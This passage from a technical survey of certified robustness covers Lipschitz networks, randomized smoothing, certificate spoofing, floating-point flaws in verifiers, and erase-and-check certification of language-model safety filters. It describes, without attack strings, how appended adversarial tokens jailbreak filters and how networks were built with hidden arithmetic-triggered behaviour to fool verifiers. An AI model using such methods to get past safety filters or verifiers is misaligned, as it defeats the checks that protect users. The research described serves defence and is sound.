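| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for radius 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | | |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | 41.0 | | | 22.4 |

The best earlier Lipschitz result they list for ImageNet at radius 1 was 14.2%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), a later comparison of deterministic ImageNet certificates, also ranks LipNeXt first. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, sixteen times as many parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. More training data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.

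As with interval-based training, obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Unconstrained ImageNet classifiers get well over 80% right, against 57% here. The radius is also small. Within an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, an attacker can change a single colour value by 36 steps, or change all 150,528 values of a typical 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture equally, by less than a tenth of a step each.

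### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

The recipe fails for transformers because of their attention layers. A transformer splits the input into pieces called tokens, such as patches of an image, and attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of one token with another, so attention in effect multiplies the input by itself.

Three tokens that are single numbers, $t$, $a$ and $-a$, are enough to show the effect. If the weights are proportional to $e^{t\cdot t}$, $e^{t\cdot a}$ and $e^{-t\cdot a}$, the first token becomes

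$$o(t)=\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+a\,e^{ta}-a\,e^{-ta}}{e^{t^2}+e^{ta}+e^{-ta}},$$

and the slope of this function at $t=0$ is $(1+2a^2)/3$. That is 67 for $a=10$ and 6,667 for $a=100$. Since $a$ can be as large as one likes, no single $L$ covers all inputs. Restricting the inputs to a fixed range would give a finite constant, but often a very large one.

Some attention layers avoid the problem, for instance by replacing the products with squared distances, but the bound for that version gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the better of two certified vision transformers reaches 21.7% on ImageNet at radius 36/255, about half of LipNeXt's figure.

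### A majority vote under noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, transformers included, because it puts no condition on the network's layers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard form in 2019. Take a base classifier $f$ and an image $x$. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, run $f$, and repeat. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often. If that class has probability $p>1/2$ under the noise, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within the $\ell_2$ radius

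$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$.

The proof in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) relies on a Lipschitz bound. For each class $c$, let $p_c(x)$ be its share of the vote at $x$ and define $h_c(x)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$. The key lemma is that $h_c$ is 1-Lipschitz for every base classifier.

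The case of a flat decision boundary explains the lemma. Suppose $f$ returns $c$ on one side of a plane and something else on the other, and $x$ lies on the $c$ side at distance $r$ from the plane. Then $p_c=\Phi(r/\sigma)$ and $h_c=r$, so moving straight towards the plane lowers $h_c$ by exactly the distance moved. Among all base classifiers with the same vote share at $x$, this one's share can fall fastest, so for any base classifier, $h_c$ changes by at most the distance moved.

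Suppose class $A$ wins at $x$ but class $B$ does at least as well at $x+\delta$. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ lowers $h_A$ by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ and raises $h_B$ by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so the gap $h_A(x)-h_B(x)$ is at most $2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The shares of $A$ and $B$ add up to at most 1, so $p_B\le 1-p_A$ and therefore $h_B(x)\le -h_A(x)$. This makes the gap at least $2h_A(x)$, so any change that flips the vote must satisfy $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\ge h_A(x)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

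With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p$ at least 0.99, the certified radius is $0.5\times2.326$, or 1.16. But nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network. Instead, the program counts votes over $N$ noisy copies and calculates a lower confidence limit for $p$, usually with a failure probability of $\alpha=0.001$. If all $N$ votes agree, the limit is $\alpha^{1/N}$, because any smaller $p$ would produce a unanimous vote with probability below $\alpha$. For 10,000 copies this limit is 0.99931, which caps the radius at 1.60 when $\sigma=0.5$. Using 100,000 copies takes ten times the computing time and raises the cap to 1.91.

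### The dimension barrier

An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 can't be compared directly with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, because changing every one of $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $R$ therefore covers an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt d$. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists the same formula for Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, 1.16 becomes 0.021, a little over 5/255. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values, it becomes 0.003, which is less than the 1/255 step between adjacent colour values.

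Stronger noise does not solve this. To certify 8/255 on ImageNet with $p=0.99$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 5.2, so the base classifier would have to recognise the picture 99% of the time through noise about five times as large as the range from black to white.

Two theorems from 2020 show that a different kind of noise would not help much either. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for a broad class of noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each value. Greg Yang and colleagues found essentially the same limit for any noise distribution, as long as the certificate uses only the vote shares.

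As with the weighted sums described earlier, an attacker's small shifts add up while random noise largely cancels. Raising all $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ raises their average by $\varepsilon$, but the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt d$. Once $\varepsilon$ is several times larger than this, a base classifier that relies on the average could vote almost unanimously for one class before the change and for another after it. A real image classifier may not behave like that, but the vote shares at $x$ can't rule it out. The barrier therefore limits what these certificates can prove, and a smoothed classifier may resist larger changes than its certificate covers.

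### Denoising and adjustable noise

Smoothing works with any base classifier, but the certificates are poor if the classifier fails on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with $\sigma=0.5$. A network trained only on clean images had 0% certified accuracy at radius 1, while one trained on noisy images had 21.8%. Denoised smoothing avoids the need to train the classifier on noisy images. It passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network that removes noise, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier $f$, so the theorem applies unchanged.

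Raising $\sigma$ allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues let the noise level vary from image to image. This can break the proof, because an altered image might get a different noise level from the original, and the two votes would then come from different smoothed classifiers. They prove that the certificate still holds within any region where the noise level is constant. To establish such a region, they also smooth the network that sets the noise level, which gives a certified radius within which that level doesn't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two procedures share the allowed failure probability.

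These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per image:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Chosen per image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

And on ImageNet:

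| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zeros appear because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. With 10,000 copies and a noise level of 0.25, that limit is 0.80. Choosing the noise level for each image gives reasonable results at every radius with a single classifier, and it beats Multiscale, an earlier method of this kind, at most radii. But at every radius in the ImageNet table, one of the two fixed levels does better, so a fixed level is the better choice for someone who knows in advance which radius matters.

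Smoothing is well ahead of Lipschitz-bounded networks on ImageNet, where the best fixed noise level certifies 52.4% of images at radius 1 and LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. The two are much closer on CIFAR-10, where smoothing certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5 and LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42).

LipNeXt, however, needs only one run of the network per certificate, while smoothing needs thousands. On one consumer graphics card, Sun and colleagues measured 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing and 22.58 seconds when the noise was chosen for each image. At 22.58 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 2.6 days. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, so the 50,000 images in the standard validation set would take 71 days.

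### Which classifier the guarantee covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote $g$, not to the base network $f$. An attacker may still be able to fool $f$ with a tiny change to the same image, so a system that runs $f$ only once per image to save time has no guarantee. The deployed system has to add the noise and count the votes for every input, and abstain when the count is too close.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, unlike that of a Lipschitz certificate. With $\alpha=0.001$, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of overstating the radius because of favourable noise samples. Over 10,000 test images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average.

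Sun and colleagues formalised all their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This removes nearly all doubt about the mathematics, but the formalisation does not cover the program that draws the noise and counts the votes.

Hong and colleagues handle adjustable noise differently. One version of their method generates a separate noise level for every pixel from the clean image, and the theorem keeps those levels fixed while the attacker alters the image. The theorem is valid for a vote with fixed noise, but a deployed system may receive only the altered image. It would then generate different noise levels and run a different smoothed classifier from the one in the theorem. Sun and colleagues' certified noise level solves this problem.

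### A fast substitute that does not bind the network

Lin and colleagues try to avoid the thousands of runs with Laplace-bridged smoothing, which runs the network once and approximates everything up to the last layer by a linear function around the image. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise on the input gives roughly Gaussian scores. The method converts these into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. It then counts how often the leading class has the highest probability and puts the resulting confidence limit into the formula $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, this reduced the time per image for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

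The confidence limit is valid for samples from the Dirichlet distribution, but the smoothing theorem requires a limit on the real network's vote share. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the scores vary little. They do not bound the error of the linear approximation, which has to hold far from the original image. With $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is about 28 units away, while the certified radii are around 1.

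The paper's own results suggest that the error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct sampling gives a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0 and 0% at radius 1, while the new method gives 85.4% and 75.2%. With $\sigma=0.5$, a certificate of radius 1 requires at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies to get the correct label. The new method's results therefore imply that three quarters of the test images meet this threshold, but direct sampling of the same kind of network, with the same number of copies, found none that did.

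The certificate does not cover the linear approximation either, because the proof of the smoothing theorem compares the votes of one fixed base classifier at two nearby inputs, and this method builds a new approximation at each input. The figures may be useful as quick estimates, but they guarantee nothing about the network, its vote or the approximation.

### Guarantees on average over inputs

Zargarbashi and colleagues also replace the slow calculation with a fast one, but they prove a limit on how often the fast one is wrong. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the input once, runs the network once, and approves the image if the predicted class scores above a threshold. They set the threshold by running full randomized smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images as well, so that the proxy rarely approves an image that smoothing fails to certify.

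The resulting guarantee is marginal, which means that it holds on average over future inputs. An attacker may alter each picture within the radius. Even so, the probability that a picture is approved although the alteration has flipped its label is at most 5%. (A small allowance for errors in the smoothing certificates themselves raises this to 5.1%.)

The attacker's changes could raise the approval rate, so the threshold has to meet a stricter limit on the unaltered images, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the limit is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. A few hundred images are too few to establish a rate as low as 0.08%, so the basic method certifies nothing at radius 0.75. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image can certify at that radius.

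On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full smoothing of a ResNet-50 certified 70.1% of pictures, using 2,000 runs of the network per picture. The proxy approved 56.1% using 51 runs, 50 of them for the vote that chooses the label. Its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran full smoothing only on the pictures that the proxy rejected, the share rose to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per picture. This is slightly more than full smoothing alone certified because it includes some false approvals.

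The 5% is a share of all inputs, so the share among approved inputs can be higher. At radius 0.5 the proxy approved only 29% of pictures, so the guarantee allows about one in six approvals to be false, although the measured rate was far lower. The error rate can also exceed 5% for a rare class or an unlucky set of calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing a large data set or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. The guarantee assumes that the original pictures come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit, not just how to alter them, can pick the kinds on which the proxy fails most often.

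## Valid certificates that cover the wrong label, the wrong changes or the wrong arithmetic

A correct certificate can still leave the person who relies on it unprotected. The network may give the same wrong answer throughout the perturbation set, or the changes that matter in practice may lie outside that set. The computer running the network may also round numbers in ways the proof doesn't account for. Experiments have demonstrated all three problems.

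### Altered digits that people relabel

Certified accuracy assumes that every image in the perturbation set has the same correct label as the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, which lets every pixel move by up to 40% of the range from black to white. This limit is very generous, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could be robust on digits of two different classes.

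Their program took 100 test digits. For each one it found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that image to choose a change within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's digits and for 88% of the handmade ones.

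Tramèr and colleagues then tested another group's network, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at this limit. The network gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 digits. It agreed with the people on only 63% of those digits and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof contained no error, but the network's accuracy under attack was below 87% because many of the altered digits had become different digits. Images whose correct label changes while the network's answer stays the same are called invariance-based adversarial examples.

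A smaller limit reduces the problem. At 0.3, people relabelled 21% of the program's digits and 26% of the handmade ones. But no single radius suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of $\ell_2$ size 19 to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that a viewer can't see. A classifier should react to the first and ignore the second, but any $\ell_2$ limit that allows one also allows the other.

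A better distance is also hard to find. If some distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, by choosing the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

For photographs, this is mostly a future problem. The certified $\ell_2$ radii in the previous section reach about 2, far below 19, although a picture of a small object might need a much smaller change. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a finding that $\ell_\infty$ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images.

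### Certificates for wrong answers

Researchers usually compute certificates for untouched test images whose labels they know. A deployed system computes a certificate for whatever input it receives, which somebody may already have altered. Cullen and colleagues point out that such a certificate does not show whether an attack has taken place. Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and, under noise, votes for the same class 75% of the time. With $\sigma=0.5$, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34.

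Attackers can also obtain certificates for wrong answers from accurate classifiers. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, called this certificate spoofing. They searched for altered pictures that still looked natural but lay deep inside the region of a wrong class, so that nearly all their noisy copies got the same wrong label. In one case a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius. These are the average certified radii for smoothed classifiers:

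| Data set and noise level | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a large radius was, if anything, a sign of an attack. On ImageNet with stronger noise, the spoofed radii were clearly smaller than the natural ones, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 1,000 classes as targets there, so trying more might have produced larger spoofed radii.

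Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, found that much smaller changes are enough if the attacker concentrates them on the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier. They attacked ImageNet pictures that the classifiers had labelled correctly and certified. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks with a noise level of 0.25, they obtained a certificate for a wrong class they had chosen in more than 80% of cases, compared with just over 20% for the 2020 attack. They also asked online workers which attack's pictures looked more natural, and the workers chose the new attack's 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the size of the change. Because the workers were comparing the two attacks with each other, their choices do not establish that people would fail to notice the changes.

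In one printed example, the original picture has a certified radius of 0.40, and the altered one has a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. Both certificates are valid. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, because an image in both would have two labels. The altered picture must then be at least $0.40+1.23=1.63$ away from the original, and the actual distance is about 4. Spoofing always takes a change larger than the original image's certified radius, so it doesn't contradict any guarantee.

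Defenders of certification can reply that the usual measure, certified accuracy, also requires a correct label. The classifier that ignores its input would have a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so the reply fully answers that example. It also answers the worry about spoofing if attackers start from pictures like those in the test set and stay within the stated radius, but certified accuracy gives no protection against larger changes.

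The reply does not help with the relabelled digits, because certified accuracy is calculated on the assumption that the original label is correct throughout the ball. The 87% was itself a certified accuracy. The user of a running system also cannot tell from a test-set average which of today's answers are right. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal for such a user is a missing certificate. They accept that even partial protection is worth having, but they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions.

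### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Publishing certificates can make attacks easier. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses them to speed up the search for small adversarial changes. A certificate for the attacker's current image guarantees that every image within its radius gets the same label, so the search can skip that region. Once the attacker finds an image with a wrong label, that image's certificate gives a distance the attacker can move back towards the original without losing the wrong label, which makes the change smaller.

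On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.5, this attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median change of 0.83. Projected gradient descent, the search used in adversarial training, succeeded on 92% with a median of 0.92. On ImageNet, this attack succeeded on only 63% of images with a median of 1.14, while projected gradient descent succeeded on 82% with a median of 2.05. Each median covers only that attack's successes, so the gap between the ImageNet medians may partly reflect which images each attack could fool.

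All of these adversarial examples lay outside the certified radius, as the theorem requires. On CIFAR-10, the new attack's changes were typically 56% larger than the radius. The true distance to the nearest wrong answer lies between the radius and the size of the attack's change, so comparing the two also helps to measure how cautious the certificates are.

Cullen and colleagues advise operators to release only the predicted class. Anyone who has the vote shares and the noise level can calculate the radius, so keeping only the radius secret is not enough. An attacker could still train a copy of the network and compute certificates for the copy, though this would take more effort.

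### Shifts, stickers and brightness

Many ordinary changes to a picture are large by the distances that certificates use. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, simple arithmetic gives these sizes:

| Change | $\ell_\infty$ size | $\ell_2$ size |
|---|---|---|
| Shift a vertical edge between black and white by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 |
| Put a white sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a black area | 1 | 8.7 |
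| Add random noise with standard deviation 0.05 | about 0.19 | about 2.8 |
| Brighten every value by 10/255 | 0.039 | 2.2 |

All four lie outside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 2, so the certificate doesn't show whether a network handles them well. It may do so anyway, and one trained on noisy images will probably cope with the noise. Rotations are similar to shifts because they also move edges.

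Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with interval bounds for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. They smoothly lightened and darkened the images by more than that limit, without changing the colour balance. The networks gave a correct label with a certificate on about 28% of natural images, and a wrong label with a certificate on about 33% of altered images. The changes were chosen to produce wrong labels with certificates, so these figures do not predict how the networks would behave under ordinary changes of lighting.

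Cullen and colleagues warn that a guarantee also weakens when the attacker and defender measure distance differently. An $\ell_2$ certificate covers only a small $\ell_\infty$ radius. Similarly, an $\ell_\infty$ certificate of radius 8/255 guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only 8/255, because an attacker allowed a larger $\ell_2$ change could change a single input value by more than 8/255.

Widening the perturbation set answers this objection directly. A small rotation depends on one number, its angle, so a proof can treat the angle as an input and cover every value in a range. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues published certified defences against stickers and other patches in 2020, and Cullen and colleagues mention certificates for text that cover a limited number of edits. Each kind of change needs its own proof, and separate proofs for rotation and noise do not cover a picture that an attacker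 has both rotated and made noisy.

Wider sets also make training harder. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an attacker who rotates and shifts each digit slightly and then adds $\ell_\infty$ noise. As the noise limit grew, training a network to resist both became harder. But these networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained against noise alone, so widening the set this way also eased the first problem. The networks trained against large changes still did worse on those digits than an undefended network. The defended networks had only adversarial training, so none of these results came with certificates.

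### Rounding errors at the edge of a proof

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of each operation. Rounding in either the verifier's calculations or the network's can therefore invalidate a certificate.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this known weakness systematically. Others had already noticed that Reluplex, the program that checked the ACAS Xu networks, occasionally gave incorrect results. Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, which is supposed to be both sound and complete. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then looked for a nearby image that the network, when run, labelled differently. Across 64 images and five standard ways of computing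 the network's convolutions, they refuted the robustness claim in 82 of 320 cases. With one fast but less precise convolution method, they succeeded on 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 images.

All of these images were at the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, the linear-relaxation method described earlier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose by more than the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard still got a false proof from CROWN by designing a network to produce one.

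Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether similar slack protects Lipschitz certificates. The certifier had been proved correct and computed in exact fractions, so only rounding in the running network could cause errors. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary trained networks, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the radii people use in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched around every certified test image and found no ordinary digital image that refuted a certificate.

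Murray then altered the networks so that their rounding errors grew enormously while their behaviour in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were now false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. In practice, rounding is therefore a minor risk for users who train their own networks honestly but a serious one for anyone using a network from an untrusted source.

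### Sums that depend on their order

Adding up the same numbers in a different order can give a different floating-point result. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, which is one too few to store $2^{53}+1$. With the usual rounding, the computer stores $2^{53}$ instead, and so

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0, \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

A network adds up long lists of products, and the order of those additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On some systems, the order changes unpredictably from one run to the next.

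Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Careful interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, is theoretically sound, but the sum above shows that it may not be practically sound. If the verifier computes $(2^{53}-2^{53})+1$, no rounding is needed and the interval is exactly $[1,1]$. A deployed network that adds in the other order outputs 0, outside the interval.

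The problem disappears if the verifier calculates in the same order as the deployed network. The sum $2^{53}+1$ then becomes the interval from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+2$, and subtracting $2^{53}$ leaves $[0,2]$, which contains both possible results. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound in general if the environment is deterministic and the verifier uses its exact order, precision and rounding. They also prove that if the environment may use any order, there is always some input and some order for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. The more refined methods they examined fail in the same way, because for a plain sum of known numbers those methods reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it.

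A verifier could base its lower bound on the order of addition that gives the lowest result. But simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help either, because the proof would still be about the network computed in exact arithmetic, not the deployed one.

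To test real verifiers, they hid a second behaviour in an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy. The network worked normally in some computing environments, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% in others. Either the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions triggered the hidden behaviour. One version worked normally on a graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time but failed when it handled them one at a time.

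They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have refused to certify any of them:

| Trigger | Failures seen in deployment | Configurations that issued false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

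The tested programs included β-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ. β-CROWN is part of the verifier that won the 2025 competition, and the designers of DeepPoly and DeepZ had taken floating-point errors into account. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck.

The strength of this evidence varies. The precision failures are real, but a user can avoid them by verifying and running the network at the same precision. In the last row, the hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments, so the failure that the verifiers missed was possible but not observed. All the networks were built to deceive, as in Murray's experiment.

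### Proofs about the program that runs

There are several ways to close the arithmetic gap. Murray adds a safety allowance to the Lipschitz check. The usual check compares the margin $M(x)$ with $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ here limits how fast the margin itself can change. The new one requires

$$M(x) > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ is a proven limit on how much rounding can distort the margins, at $x$ and everywhere else in the ball. The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. In single precision, the allowance cost less than four percentage points of certified accuracy on five of six networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, and measuring the actual rounding errors before deployment brought it back up to 27.5%. In double precision the cost was zero. In half precision, which has only 11 significant digits, the method certified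 nothing.

This answers the objection about rounding for networks that run under the standard floating-point rules, which Murray's theory assumes. Few tools offer as much, and according to Murray, five of the seven in the 2025 competition, including the winner, assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment in which the network runs, such as a fixed and known order of operations. The alternative is to change the arithmetic so that the order doesn't matter. Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of a fixed step, so adding them is exact as long as the total stays within range. Jia and Rinard suggested a related method in 2020, in which the network rounds its results to a grid so coarse that all implementations agree. The user has to convert the network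 to the new arithmetic, and the certificate applies to the converted version.

General tools for finding software bugs can also verify the program's source code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight such tools did on 912 problems. In its best configuration, ESBMC made no mistakes, but it settled only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled 371 correctly and reported nonexistent violations in another 121. In every configuration, PeSCo declared at least ten false properties proved.

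## Guarantees for language models against hostile prompts

Pixel values and sensor readings can change by tiny amounts, so a certificate for them can cover a ball of nearby inputs. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its users can type anything. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway, and many jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request.

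Most defences against jailbreaks are supported only by tests, and tailored attacks have broken many of them. The verifiers and Lipschitz bounds described earlier cannot yet handle transformers with billions of parameters, so the main certificates for language models treat the model as a black box and apply to a procedure wrapped around it.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start from a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, as one such filter. It caught all 120 harmful prompts in a test set, but an automated attack reduced its detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens to each prompt.

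Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the same filter several times. Against text added at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to the last $d$.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose $d$ is 20 and an attacker adds five tokens to a harmful request. The version with five tokens erased is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the procedure flags the altered prompt too, whatever the five tokens are. The theorem states this for an average over harmful prompts $P$ and any added sequence $a$ of at most $d$ tokens:

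$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathrm{EC}(P+a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[F(P)\big]$$

Here $F(P)$ is 1 if the filter flags $P$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{EC}$ is defined the same way for the whole procedure. The proof does not depend on how the attacker found the tokens or how the filter works internally.

The right-hand side, the guaranteed detection rate, is the filter's detection rate on unaltered prompts. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it caught 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection, so the certified rate is 92%. The other 8% can get past the filter without any added tokens. With DistilBERT as the filter, the certified rate is 100%, but it was measured on only 120 prompts. Catching all 120 establishes, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 97.5%, and only for prompts like those in AdvBench.

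Unlike randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote, this method labels a prompt harmful if even one erased version is flagged. A majority vote over the same erased versions could certify against at most $d/2$ added tokens. The one-sided rule suits this problem because attackers have little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

The certified detection rate doesn't account for false alarms, since a filter that flagged every prompt would score 100%. Each extra version the filter checks is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 30 tokens erased from the end, the procedure passed more than 97% of safe prompts with either filter. ChatGPT wrote those prompts, which include requests to describe Marie Curie's life or the folklore of Halloween. Harmless questions about explosives or computer security would be a harder test.

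### How the number of checks grows

An attacker may also insert a block of tokens in the middle of the request, or scatter single tokens through it. The procedure then has to erase every block, or every set of tokens, that the attacker could have added. Take a request of 16 tokens, about the average for AdvBench, with 20 tokens added, and let $d$ be 20:

| Where the added tokens may be | What the procedure erases | Runs of the filter |
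|---|---|---|
| At the end | the last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | every block of up to 20 tokens | 531 |
| Scattered | every set of up to 20 tokens | about 55 billion |

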